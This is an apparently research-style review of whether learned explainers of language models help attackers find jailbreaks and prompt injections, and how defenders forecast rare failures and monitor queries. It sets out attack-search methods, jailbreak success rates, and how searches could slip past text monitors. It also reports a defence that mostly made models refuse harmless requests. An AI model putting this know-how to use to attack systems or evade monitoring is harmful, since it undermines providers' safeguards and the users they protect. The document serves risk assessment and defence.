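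### Whether a model predicts itself best

Karvonen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B for privileged access. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training.

Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage with the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, since an earlier test with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B found no advantage on hints either. They also suggest that varied conversations may require more training data, because both models would first have to learn how the target generally behaves, which is quick with hints, before private information could make a difference.

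The two tasks also give explainers different information. In the hint study, explainers had to predict an answer they had not seen, which a model can do for itself by answering the question. In CHIVE, explainers see the target's response and how often the behaviour usually occurs, and only have to predict whether an edit would make a large difference. Any model can therefore read in the transcript much of what the target could find out about itself.

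The training method is another possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues used LoRA at rank 64, below the rank at which *Introspective Coupling* found that explanations began to follow a model's own changed behaviour. But *Introspective Coupling* measured something different, and LoRA worked as well as training all the weights when Li and colleagues had Llama describe its own internal features. The lack of a penalty for drift does not seem to be the cause, because Karvonen and colleagues tried one on Qwen3-8B and its forecasts did not improve.

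The difference in available information seems the most likely explanation, though neither study varied these factors one at a time. If this explanation is right, privileged access matters most when an outsider has seen little of the target's behaviour, and much less once transcripts are available.

### Explanations from untrained models

Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain itself without training it first, but researchers disagree about how far to trust its explanations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of these explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that they cannot generally be trusted.

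In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models for edits that would reverse the models' own answers. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers ran each model on all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew which changes would reverse each prediction.

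When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on average, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often suggested the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When they asked for the smallest change, success on the income task fell to 36%, because the models usually changed too little. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any of the three tasks.

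Random variation does not explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Difficulty with arithmetic does not explain them either, since o3 could always identify the smallest of several changes. In the 30 reasoning transcripts the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own response to a suggested change. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

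Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking a different question. They tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. The observer, another language model, made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

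NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is its accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it gains 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, so the score is 30%.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models in the study, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, equivalent to an accuracy gain of about 4 to 11 percentage points. Scores also varied by subject, averaging 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped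 the men and women, it chose to swerve.

This study also found some privileged access. Explanations from the model itself scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. But the unrelated models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was available to an outsider who saw only the question and the answer.

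The two results are compatible. An explanation that age mattered most can help an observer guess what a model will predict for an older patient, without revealing the exact age at which the prediction changes. A person searching for a small edit needs that exact point, and untrained models performed worst at finding it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that models' explanations, as well as their answers, vary from run to run, which complicates all such tests. In a 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect observer could have scored only 78% for Qwen3-32B because the model's answers varied. The actual score was 36%, so randomness accounted for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

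Karvonen and colleagues also found that the benefit disappeared on harder material. The untrained Qwen models' explanations of unexpected behaviours in real conversations did not improve observers' forecasts. Training the models to write fuller explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the new explanations described specific edits confidently but were often wrong about their effects.

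## Whether a learned explainer makes harmful inputs easier to find

Learned explainers can forecast the effects of some edits, but that alone does not make them useful for attacks. An attacker gains from a released explainer only if four things are true:

1. The explainer can predict which edits would change the target's behaviour.
2. It stays accurate on the unusual inputs that an attacker tries.
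3. Asking it is cheaper, or less visible, than asking the target.
4. It adds to what the attacker can already do.

Each of these is a matter of degree. For example, an explainer might save most of the work of searching ordinary inputs but very little of the work of searching unusual ones.

### How accurate the forecasts need to be

There is fairly good evidence that explainers can predict the effects of edits. Training on a target's behaviour made their forecasts much more accurate, both for hints and in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on real conversations. Forecasts can also help a search even if they are often wrong, as a harmless example shows.

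Suppose a chatbot keeps making a coding error, and a programmer has thought of 1,000 edits to the prompt, 20 of which would fix the error. Testing the edits in random order takes about 50 trials for each one that works. The programmer could instead test only the edits that a predictor flags as promising.

| Predictor | Working edits flagged | Useless edits flagged | Trials per working edit |
|---|---|---|---|
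| None (test everything) | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 50 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | about 7 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 40% | 12 of 20 | 392 of 980 | about 34 |

The weaker predictor catches three-quarters as many working edits as the better one, but it saves only a third of the work because it also flags four times as many useless edits. In general, the number of trials per working edit is

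T = 1 + (F/H) × (1 − p)/p

where p is the share of edits that work, H is the share of working edits that the predictor flags, and F is the share of useless edits that it wrongly flags. Useless edits outnumber working ones by 49 to 1 here, so a few extra percentage points of false alarms cost far more than a few missed successes.

Drug researchers face the same problem when they use software to choose which of a billion chemicals to study in detail. *DOCKSTRING*, a benchmark for computer-aided drug design, scores such screening by the enrichment factor, which is the success rate among the selected candidates divided by the success rate in the whole collection. The two predictors in the table have enrichment factors of about 7 and 1.5. The factor cannot exceed H/F, which is 8 for the better predictor, however rare the working edits are.

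Published tests of explainers don't show what H and F would be in an attacker's search. Karvonen and colleagues' false claims were all plausible, whereas an ordinary pool of candidates would contain many edits that are easier to rule out, so their test may understate how useful an explainer would be. But they also removed cases in which a behaviour changed for no apparent reason, because they didn't expect anyone to predict such changes. An example is a story whose main character became Anna instead of Sarah after a minor change of wording. Some jailbreaks may work through this kind of instability, and an explainer would tend to miss them.

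Karvonen and colleagues' main findings held when they put the removed cases back, so the filtering is not a decisive objection. They also point out that some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how accurate an explainer could become. The evidence is weakest for refusals, which matter most for jailbreaks. Guo, Ruis and colleagues found refusals the hardest of three behaviours for a trained model to explain.

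### Why a search favours inputs that the explainer overrates

Attackers tend to try inputs unlike those in an explainer's training data. Karvonen and colleagues' explainers stayed accurate on prompts from a source they had not trained on, which is the best evidence that accuracy can carry over to unfamiliar inputs. But nobody had chosen those prompts to exploit the explainers' mistakes.

Other predictors have done much worse on unfamiliar material. Probes trained on some kinds of jailbreak were often wrong more than half the time about a new kind. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier training method that improved results by 35 percentage points when the cue was a planted hint, but by only 2 on general benchmark questions.

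Accuracy also falls near the point where a model's decision changes. Gondil used d′ to measure how well GPT-5.2's forecasts separated refusals from answers. The score was 2.40 over all requests but only 0.51 on those the model usually answered and sometimes refused. The two predictors in the coding example have d′ scores of 2.12 and 0.51. A predictor that performs like the better one overall could therefore perform like the weaker one on close decisions, and save a third of the work instead of six-sevenths.

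Even a predictor that is equally accurate everywhere will look better than it is when someone searches with it, because the input with the highest forecast is usually one that really is better than average and that the predictor also overrates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Similarly, if a teacher gives a class one short quiz, the top scorer is probably a good student who was also lucky, and will probably do less well on the next quiz.

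Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Suppose a searcher picks the best-looking of K candidates. If the true effects have a spread (standard deviation) of s, the errors have a spread of e, and both follow bell curves, then

- apparent advantage over the average candidate = σ κ
- real advantage = h² σ κ
- overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ

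Here σ = √(s² + e²) is the spread of the forecasts, h² = s²/(s² + e²) is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows with the number of candidates K, from about 1.03 for 4 candidates to 1.77 for 16.

Suppose the candidates' success rates have a spread of 10 percentage points, and so do the predictor's errors. Of 16 candidates, the one with the highest predicted rate will appear about 25 points better than average but will actually be about 12.5 points better. If the errors are three times as large, it will appear 56 points better but will be less than 6 points better. Adding more candidates increases both the real advantage and the overstatement.

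Hu and Tang measured the effect with Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for harmless tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on that test than on 600 questions the search had not used. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

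After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. Hu and Tang prove that if every candidate is slightly worse than the current version and each round uses fresh test questions, a search that accepts every apparent improvement will produce steadily worse versions while reporting progress. Someone who edits an input repeatedly and checks each edit only against an explainer could likewise make the input worse while appearing to improve it.

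More test questions reduced the errors in their experiment because those errors came from small samples. An explainer's errors come from what it has learned, so asking it again gives much the same answer. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that an optimiser can systematically exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. Drug screening has the same problem. According to *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, searching a larger library of chemicals finds molecules with better predicted scores, but is also more likely to find artefacts that exploit weaknesses in the scoring.

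A candidate that the explainer overrates can still be a good one. In the example with equal spreads, the chosen candidate was actually 12.5 points better than average, and an attacker who tries the top few on the target will soon find out which ones work. The selection effect is therefore a limited problem for an attacker who uses an explainer to make a shortlist. It is much more serious for one who makes hundreds of changes guided by the explainer alone, because each change can add to the error.

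### Comparing two strange inputs

In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a target model's own comparisons between two versions of an input to guide a step-by-step search. They report that some language models can compare similar inputs finely enough for such a search.

Asking for a score did not work. When the researchers asked an open Qwen model to rate its confidence in what an image showed from 1 to 100, nearly all its answers were 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to reflect small improvements. Asking it to compare two versions was much more informative. The researchers checked its choices against its internal scores and found that it picked the worse version only when the two were nearly equal. It more often missed a real improvement, which slows a search but does not misdirect it.

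The search raised the success rate of prompt injection on five models from 23–42% to 55–88%. On the three models that reveal word probabilities, guiding the search with comparisons worked about as well as guiding it with those probabilities, or better. The main results don't include a search guided by random answers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the comparisons rather than from repeated attempts. In the fine-tuning experiments of Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, random guidance produced nearly half of the improvement.

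This is the best evidence that a language model can make useful forecasts about the odd inputs that arise during a search. But the model was judging itself, so it may have used information that a separate explainer would not have. The ability also depended on the model. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters always chose the first of two images, even when the researchers swapped them, while larger Qwen models gave useful answers. Karvonen and colleagues' small explainer has 8 billion parameters, but it learned to answer yes or no about large effects, which is a different skill.

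Models are less reliable when they have to recognise an attack afterwards. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) studied attacks in which someone else writes the opening of a model's reply. When models were then asked whether an attack had produced their reply, they did not answer reliably. Comparing two inputs is a different task from diagnosing a past reply, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

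### When a forecast is better than a trial

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the target model can run the edit instead of predicting its effect. They defend their forecasting test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. An attacker has no such questions, so the objection that one could just run the edit is stronger against using explainers for attacks than against using them for research.

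This argument is much weaker when trials are limited. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats calls to the target as the scarce resource, partly because providers limit them and watch for abuse. If the chatbot in the coding example allowed only ten trials, choosing edits at random would give the programmer an 18% chance of finding at least one that works. Choosing from those flagged by the better predictor would raise the chance to 79%, but the weaker predictor would raise it only to 26%.

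Logging has a similar effect even without suspensions, because the provider can study failed attacks to improve its safeguards. An attacker who sends 50 candidates therefore reveals more to the provider than one who sends seven. Forecasts made on the attacker's own computer leave no record with the provider, but the comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' search do, because the target itself has to make them. The target can also refuse, as GPT-4o mini consistently did when the researchers asked it to compare jailbreaks.

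Saving compute matters less often. An explainer as large as its target takes about as much compute per word, though it may need only one word to answer. An explainer saves the most when the target's behaviour varies from run to run. If each trial takes 30 responses, as in Karvonen and colleagues' evaluations, the better predictor in the coding example saves about 1,300 responses for each working edit it finds. But they needed between 1.4 and 2.3 million responses to edited prompts to train their small explainer. At that rate, someone who trained an explainer for this purpose would have to find more than 1,000 working edits before saving any responses. An attacker who downloads a finished explainer doesn't need to collect those training responses, so releasing one publicly helps attackers far more than publishing the method does.

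An attacker cannot run the edit on a target they cannot reach, such as a model that a company uses only internally or has not released yet. They would then need an explainer trained by someone with access, which they could get only if the developer published it before the model or somebody leaked it. An explainer for an earlier public version might also help, but only as far as the two versions respond alike to edits. The target may also be a public model set up in a way that the attacker cannot see, as when they plant text for another company's assistant to read. An explainer trained on the public model would not account for that company's own instructions and filters.

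### What attackers can do without an explainer

A forecast that saves an attacker 43 out of 50 trials is of little use if the attacker needs only four. He et al. measured how many trials an attacker needs by giving 11 published jailbreak methods the same budget of up to 100 calls to the target model per harmful request. Every response from the target counted as one call, including refusals and any responses a method used for practice. They tested 200 requests on five models: two from the Llama 3.1 family, two open models from OpenAI, and GPT-4o.

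The most successful method got a reply that the judge marked as harmful for 98.7% of requests and needed an average of 3.9 calls. A method that only made random changes, without using a language model to write anything, succeeded for 81.3%, which was better than six of the seven methods that did use one. The best set of fixed, handwritten templates succeeded for 90.7% in at most eight calls. On these targets, an explainer could hardly improve an attacker's chances and could save only a few calls.

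The ranking of methods depended on how many calls were allowed. On the smaller Llama model, a method that used a language model to refine its attempts succeeded for 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random changes. Within 100 calls, random changes were ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%. Choosing candidates carefully is most useful when few calls are allowed, so an explainer that looks valuable in a test with few calls could look useless in one with many.

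Attacks have more room for improvement on more recent closed models. He and colleagues retested four of the methods with 20 calls per request, using a different set of 100 requests and a different judge. Success rates ranged from 7% to 50% on GPT-5, from 2% to 54% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 11% to 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The providers of these models are also the most likely to notice repeated attempts, so an explainer would help most here.

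Attackers can already make fewer calls to the target by doing more computation on their own machines. The method that needed 3.9 calls repeatedly rewrote each request with the attacker's own model before sending it. No method that used a language model was the most efficient in both calls to the target and calls to the attacker's model. An explainer would also replace calls to the target with computation by the attacker, so the alternatives to it include every other way to use that computing time.

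One of those is to practise on a small open model. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), a method for testing a company's own models, uses a surrogate such as Llama 3 8B to respond to candidate attacks in place of the target. Most attacks that succeeded on the surrogate also worked on the target. Such a surrogate is free, and the searcher gets a full reply from it instead of a forecast.

Another is to use a more capable model to write the attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target. They used 22 open models as attackers, after removing the safety training that would have made them refuse, and gave them up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. They measured general capability by the score p on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and converted each score to logit(p)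 = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The gap between attacker a and target t is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

and the middle of the curves they fitted for different targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

If the attacker and the target have equal scores, this predicts success for about 31% of requests. Against a target that scores 80%, an attacker that scores 62%, close to the best in the study, would succeed on about 9% of requests, and one that scores 70% would succeed on about 15%. Attackers get this kind of improvement whenever someone releases a better open model, so an explainer would have to offer more than that to be worth using instead. Attackers could also use both, with the model writing candidates and the explainer sorting them.

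The curve describes typical targets and has exceptions. Four early Llama models were far harder to jailbreak than expected from their exam scores, probably because of Meta's safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that a weak model trained specifically for attacks might do much better than its exam score predicts, though they note that such models often transfer poorly to newer targets.

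Their experiment with judges is more directly relevant to explainers. The researchers kept the attacker the same and varied how well the judge could rank its attempts. When only the top-ranked attempt counted, better judges raised the success rate because they chose better attempts. When all 25 attempts counted, the choice of judge made almost no difference, because the judge had not improved the attempts.

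An explainer that only ranks candidates is in the same position, but it has less information than a judge, which has read the target's reply. It would therefore probably help most when the attacker can send one or two candidates and very little when they can send 25. An explainer that indicates which part of an input to change could also improve the candidates, but Panfilov and colleagues' experiment does not test that.

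An attacker who can query the target can also learn from it directly. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to alter inputs by rewarding it according to the target's responses. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the trained model reduced the target's accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. On question answering, it consistently did more damage than the same attacker without training, and it beat a strong rival method in four of six settings. The attacks caused wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and training required additional queries. But the results show that learning from a target's responses can improve an attack without any explanation of how the target works.

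The most convenient alternative is a general chatbot, which predicted the effects of edits about as well as Karvonen and colleagues' trained explainers. It may be just as good at suggesting causes to investigate. The researchers reviewed four published cases in which a tool that describes a model's internal activity had pointed to the cause of an odd behaviour, and in each case Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But a chatbot may refuse to help with an attack, whereas a downloaded explainer that answers only yes or no may not have been trained to refuse. The lack of refusals could matter more to some attackers than accuracy.

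### The nearest direct test

No published study appears to have given an attacker a trained explainer of a language model and measured how much it helped. The nearest equivalent, *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020), attacked text classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. The classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the attack replaced words with synonyms until the label changed.

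An earlier method, TextFooler, queries the target about each word in turn to find out which words matter, then tries synonyms for the most important words first. Hossam and colleagues replaced the first stage with a small network trained on a different set of reviews to identify important words. The network ranked the words without querying the target, and the second stage was unchanged.

| Reviews | Average length | Target | Queries with TextFooler | Queries with the learned ranking | Change |
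|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 words | BERT | 980.5 | 873.5 | −11% |
| IMDB | 215 words | WordCNN | 444 | 404.5 | −9% |
| IMDB | 215 words | WordLSTM | 500.2 | 440.5 | −12% |
| Amazon | 100 words | WordCNN | 378.7 | 349.4 | −8% |
| Amazon | 100 words | WordLSTM | 392.7 | 369.3 | −6% |
| MR | 20 words | BERT | 181.6 | 184.1 | +1% |
| MR | 20 words | WordCNN | 112.8 | 108.7 | −4% |
| MR | 20 words | WordLSTM | 117.5 | 114.2 | −3% |

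Both methods fooled the classifiers about equally often, so their query counts can be compared fairly. The reduction in queries was small, at most 12%, and there was none for short reviews on BERT, the strongest of the three classifiers. This is far below the tenfold reduction from explanations computed directly from an image classifier.

Querying the target about each word of a 215-word review should take about 215 queries. The learned ranking needed none of these, yet it reduced the total by only 40 to 107. The savings appear to have been small because the ranking was less accurate, so the attack had to change more words on average before the label flipped, for example 9.1 instead of 5.8 on WordCNN. The extra attempts required more queries, which offset much of the saving. Most of the remaining queries were used to try synonyms, which the network did not help with.

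An explainer trained on the target's own behaviour might have done better. Hossam and colleagues trained their network on the correct labels of other reviews, not on the target's answers, and suggested using those answers as a next step. An explainer for a language model can also predict the effect of a particular replacement, which might reduce the work needed in the second stage. On the other hand, a review classifier has only two possible answers and reacts to obvious words such as "dull", so its important words are easier to guess than the causes of a chatbot's refusal.

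Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024) used a model's explanations of its own refusals in a search for chatbot jailbreaks, described in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*. The search needed fewer queries than rival methods, but they did not report how it performed without the explanations.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test of an explainer would keep the candidates, target, judge and query budget the same and vary only how the search decides what to send next. *GPT-Red* describes a comparison of this kind, in which OpenAI's specially trained attacker and an ordinary GPT-5.5 model worked within the same testing software, and the researchers counted successful prompt injections against the amount of text each attacker had generated. Researchers testing an explainer could search for a harmless failure, such as the coding error in the earlier example,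 so they would not have to produce or publish any jailbreaks.

A test would need to compare the explainer with several baselines. Comparing it with random ordering would show whether it helps at all. Comparing it with a small open model used as a surrogate, and with a general chatbot that has read one transcript, would show whether it adds anything to what attackers already have. The explainer's marginal uplift is the difference between its performance and that of the best baseline.

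Success rates at several budgets, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100 calls, would show whether the explainer makes attacks succeed more often or only sooner. The researchers would also report how much computing the explainer used and how many of the target's responses it was trained on. Those responses matter for an attacker who trains an explainer but not for one who downloads it, so the two cases need separate totals.

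The researchers could measure the selection effect by comparing the explainer's forecasts with the real results for two groups of candidates, one chosen at random and one selected by the search. An explainer whose forecasts are accurate for the random group but much too optimistic for the selected group would help to make a shortlist but could not guide a long search. Testing it on kinds of edit missing from its training data, and on a later version of the target, would show how quickly its forecasts become unreliable.

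Such a test would also need many requests. If an explainer raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing every method on the same requests would reduce that number, but a study of 50 or 100 requests could easily miss an improvement that would matter to an attacker.

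## What the same predictors give defenders

A developer may test a chatbot on a million messages before release, and users may then send it billions. A failure that occurs once in 100 million messages probably won't appear in the test but will happen many times after release. Developers therefore have to predict some failures before seeing them, and several of their methods use the same kinds of model that could help an attacker.

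### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A chatbot's replies to the same message vary, so a message that it nearly always refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the message's elicitation probability, *p*. Even a test with no failures is informative, because some messages have a higher *p* than others.

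The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They found that the highest scores in a test roughly follow a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of messages that score above ψ, and a and b come from fitting the line to the ten highest scores. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest message in a much larger set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages fails once in a million tries and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The number of zeros falls by a third, from six to four, and the line implies the same proportional drop with each further tenfold increase in messages. The riskiest of 100,000 messages would then fail about once in 60 tries.

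Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 messages to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

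These forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of message as the testers, but attackers who adapt to the model will send different ones. The assumption can also fail in ordinary use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real chatbot messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

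Defenders can improve forecasts by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its scores on a small set of inputs better predict its worst scores on a large one, and block changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced the risk. In a simple simulated world with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for a higher score did about as well. Attackers can't do this because they have to predict the target as it is.

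Access to the weights also makes rare failures cheaper to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample replies from an altered copy of the target that produces harmful ones more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

In this formula, h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the target and the copy give that reply. If the copy gives a harmful reply one time in ten and the target one time in 10,000, each harmful reply from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the risk of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A test of one wording is therefore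 a poor guide to the others, and a learned explainer might help a developer choose which wordings to test next.

A developer can predict how often more common failures will occur by running the new model on old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the previous model's last reply from recent conversations and having the new model answer instead. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones, though the worst errors were around tenfold. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but the average error was then a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

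### Judging a model by its neighbours

Companies often deploy many versions of a model, and testing each one fully is expensive. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, use results from models that someone has already tested. They send the same questions to every model and convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two models is then

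D = (1/√m) ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

where m is the number of questions and μ₁ and μ₂ hold the two models' average replies in numerical form. These distances place the models on a map, and the attack success rates of a new model's five nearest neighbours give a forecast of its own.

The study covered 82 models from 24 providers. The forecast used at most 100 attack messages, compared with 2,622 in a full test. Helm and colleagues measured how well the forecast identified the most vulnerable quarter of the models, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect method scores 1. With 50 messages, the map alone scored 0.87. Adding how often those messages actually succeeded against the new model raised the score to 0.94.

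Most of that accuracy came from the direct test. With 50 messages, the combined method gave the map 16% of the weight, and the map reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by 0.3 percentage points. With five messages, the map reduced the error by about 5 points. The map is therefore most useful when a developer can run only a few tests per model.

Harmless questions were about as useful as a typical category of harmful questions for placing models on the map. A developer can therefore screen a model without exposing it to harmful material, but an outsider could also use harmless questions to look for weakly protected systems.

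The map can also help a developer choose a defence. Helm and colleagues placed an example of a refused attack before each user message, taking the example that worked best on one model and using it on others. Using the example from the nearest model on the map cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for the example from another model by the same provider. With a stricter judge, the figures were 22.1 and 21.2. Examples chosen on three well-placed models gave at least 93% of the benefit of using all 23 that the researchers had prepared.

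On the models for which the researchers had chosen the examples, the defence cut the share of harmless requests answered from 73% to 41%. On new attacks, harmful replies fell by about as much as harmless ones, so the defence mostly made the models refuse more requests of all kinds.

### Using a small model to check an input

Because jailbreaks often transfer between models, a small model's replies can reveal a jailbreak before the main model answers. A filter that reads only the user's message misses many jailbreaks, while one that also reads the reply has to wait for the main model to write it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, have a tiny model write several draft replies. A filter checks the drafts, and the message reaches the main model only if few enough of them look unsafe.

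The small model's drafts for harmless messages were almost never unsafe, so even one or two unsafe drafts out of 20 were a useful warning of a jailbreak. On average, the safeguard missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than the same filter reading only the message, but the reduction was 57% for one attack method and less than 8% for another.

The safeguard missed 17.38% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same filter reading the main model's reply. The standard deviation was 44.65%, so the safeguard can't have done better in every case. Its clearer advantage was speed. It caught jailbreaks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the main model's reply took up to 334 seconds on the researchers' hardware. It let through 98% of harmless messages, about as many as the other two filters. The main models dated from 2024, and newer ones may resist attacks that still work on a tiny model, which would make the tiny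 model's harmful drafts a less reliable sign of danger.

Input sensitivity can reveal a prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, and the assistant prepares to send an email. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each part X of the input supports the proposed action Y:

Δ = log P(Y | whole input) − log P(Y | input without X)

If deleting the recipe page cuts the email's probability from 50% to 0.5%, Δ is 4.6 for the page. If deleting the user's request cuts it only to 40%, Δ is 0.2 for the request. The email depends far more on the page than on the request, so the system removes instructions from the page and asks the assistant to decide again.

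A smaller stand-in model runs these deletions only before consequential actions, such as sending a message or changing a file. On two benchmarks, attack success fell to nearly zero with little loss of speed or usefulness. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a similar test of whether the user's request or outside text caused an action. The defender has an advantage here because they can test the assistant's complete input, while an attacker who plants text on a web page has to guess the rest of it.

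### Recognising a search from its queries

An attacker who searches by trial and error on the target sends it many similar inputs. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) used this to protect image classifiers. It computes a short fingerprint of each image, designed to change little when the image is slightly altered, and compares it with the fingerprints of earlier images from all accounts. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, far fewer than the thousands they needed to succeed. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded.

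Text is harder to monitor. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that an attacker can reword a message freely, so a monitor has to compare meanings, and that honest chatbot users often send similar requests too. It argues that grouping similar queries is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. A monitor can also compare refused messages. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes close similarity among them as a strong sign that someone is searching for a jailbreak.

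*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects attackers who split a harmful task across several accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts, and if a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor at the same rate of false alarms.

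The rate of wrongful refusals was 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 14,700 a day for a service with a million such conversations daily. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the people testing it reused variations of the same attack under different accounts. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

A search on a predictor leaves fewer traces because most failed attempts stay on the attacker's computer. With the better predictor in the earlier coding example, the attacker would send the target only about seven inputs for each working edit. Blacklight would probably still detect seven near-identical images, but a text monitor that waits for suspicious requests to accumulate might miss seven messages. The attacker still has to test some inputs on the target, because a long search guided only by forecasts tends to select inputs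 that the predictor overrates.

Training a predictor on the target's answers also leaves traces in the target's query traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that compares batches of 1,500 queries with normal traffic to find attackers who are copying a model. It flagged every batch that came entirely from attackers, 93.7% of batches in which they sent a tenth of the queries, and 59% of those in which they sent a twentieth. It flagged only 0.3% of normal batches.

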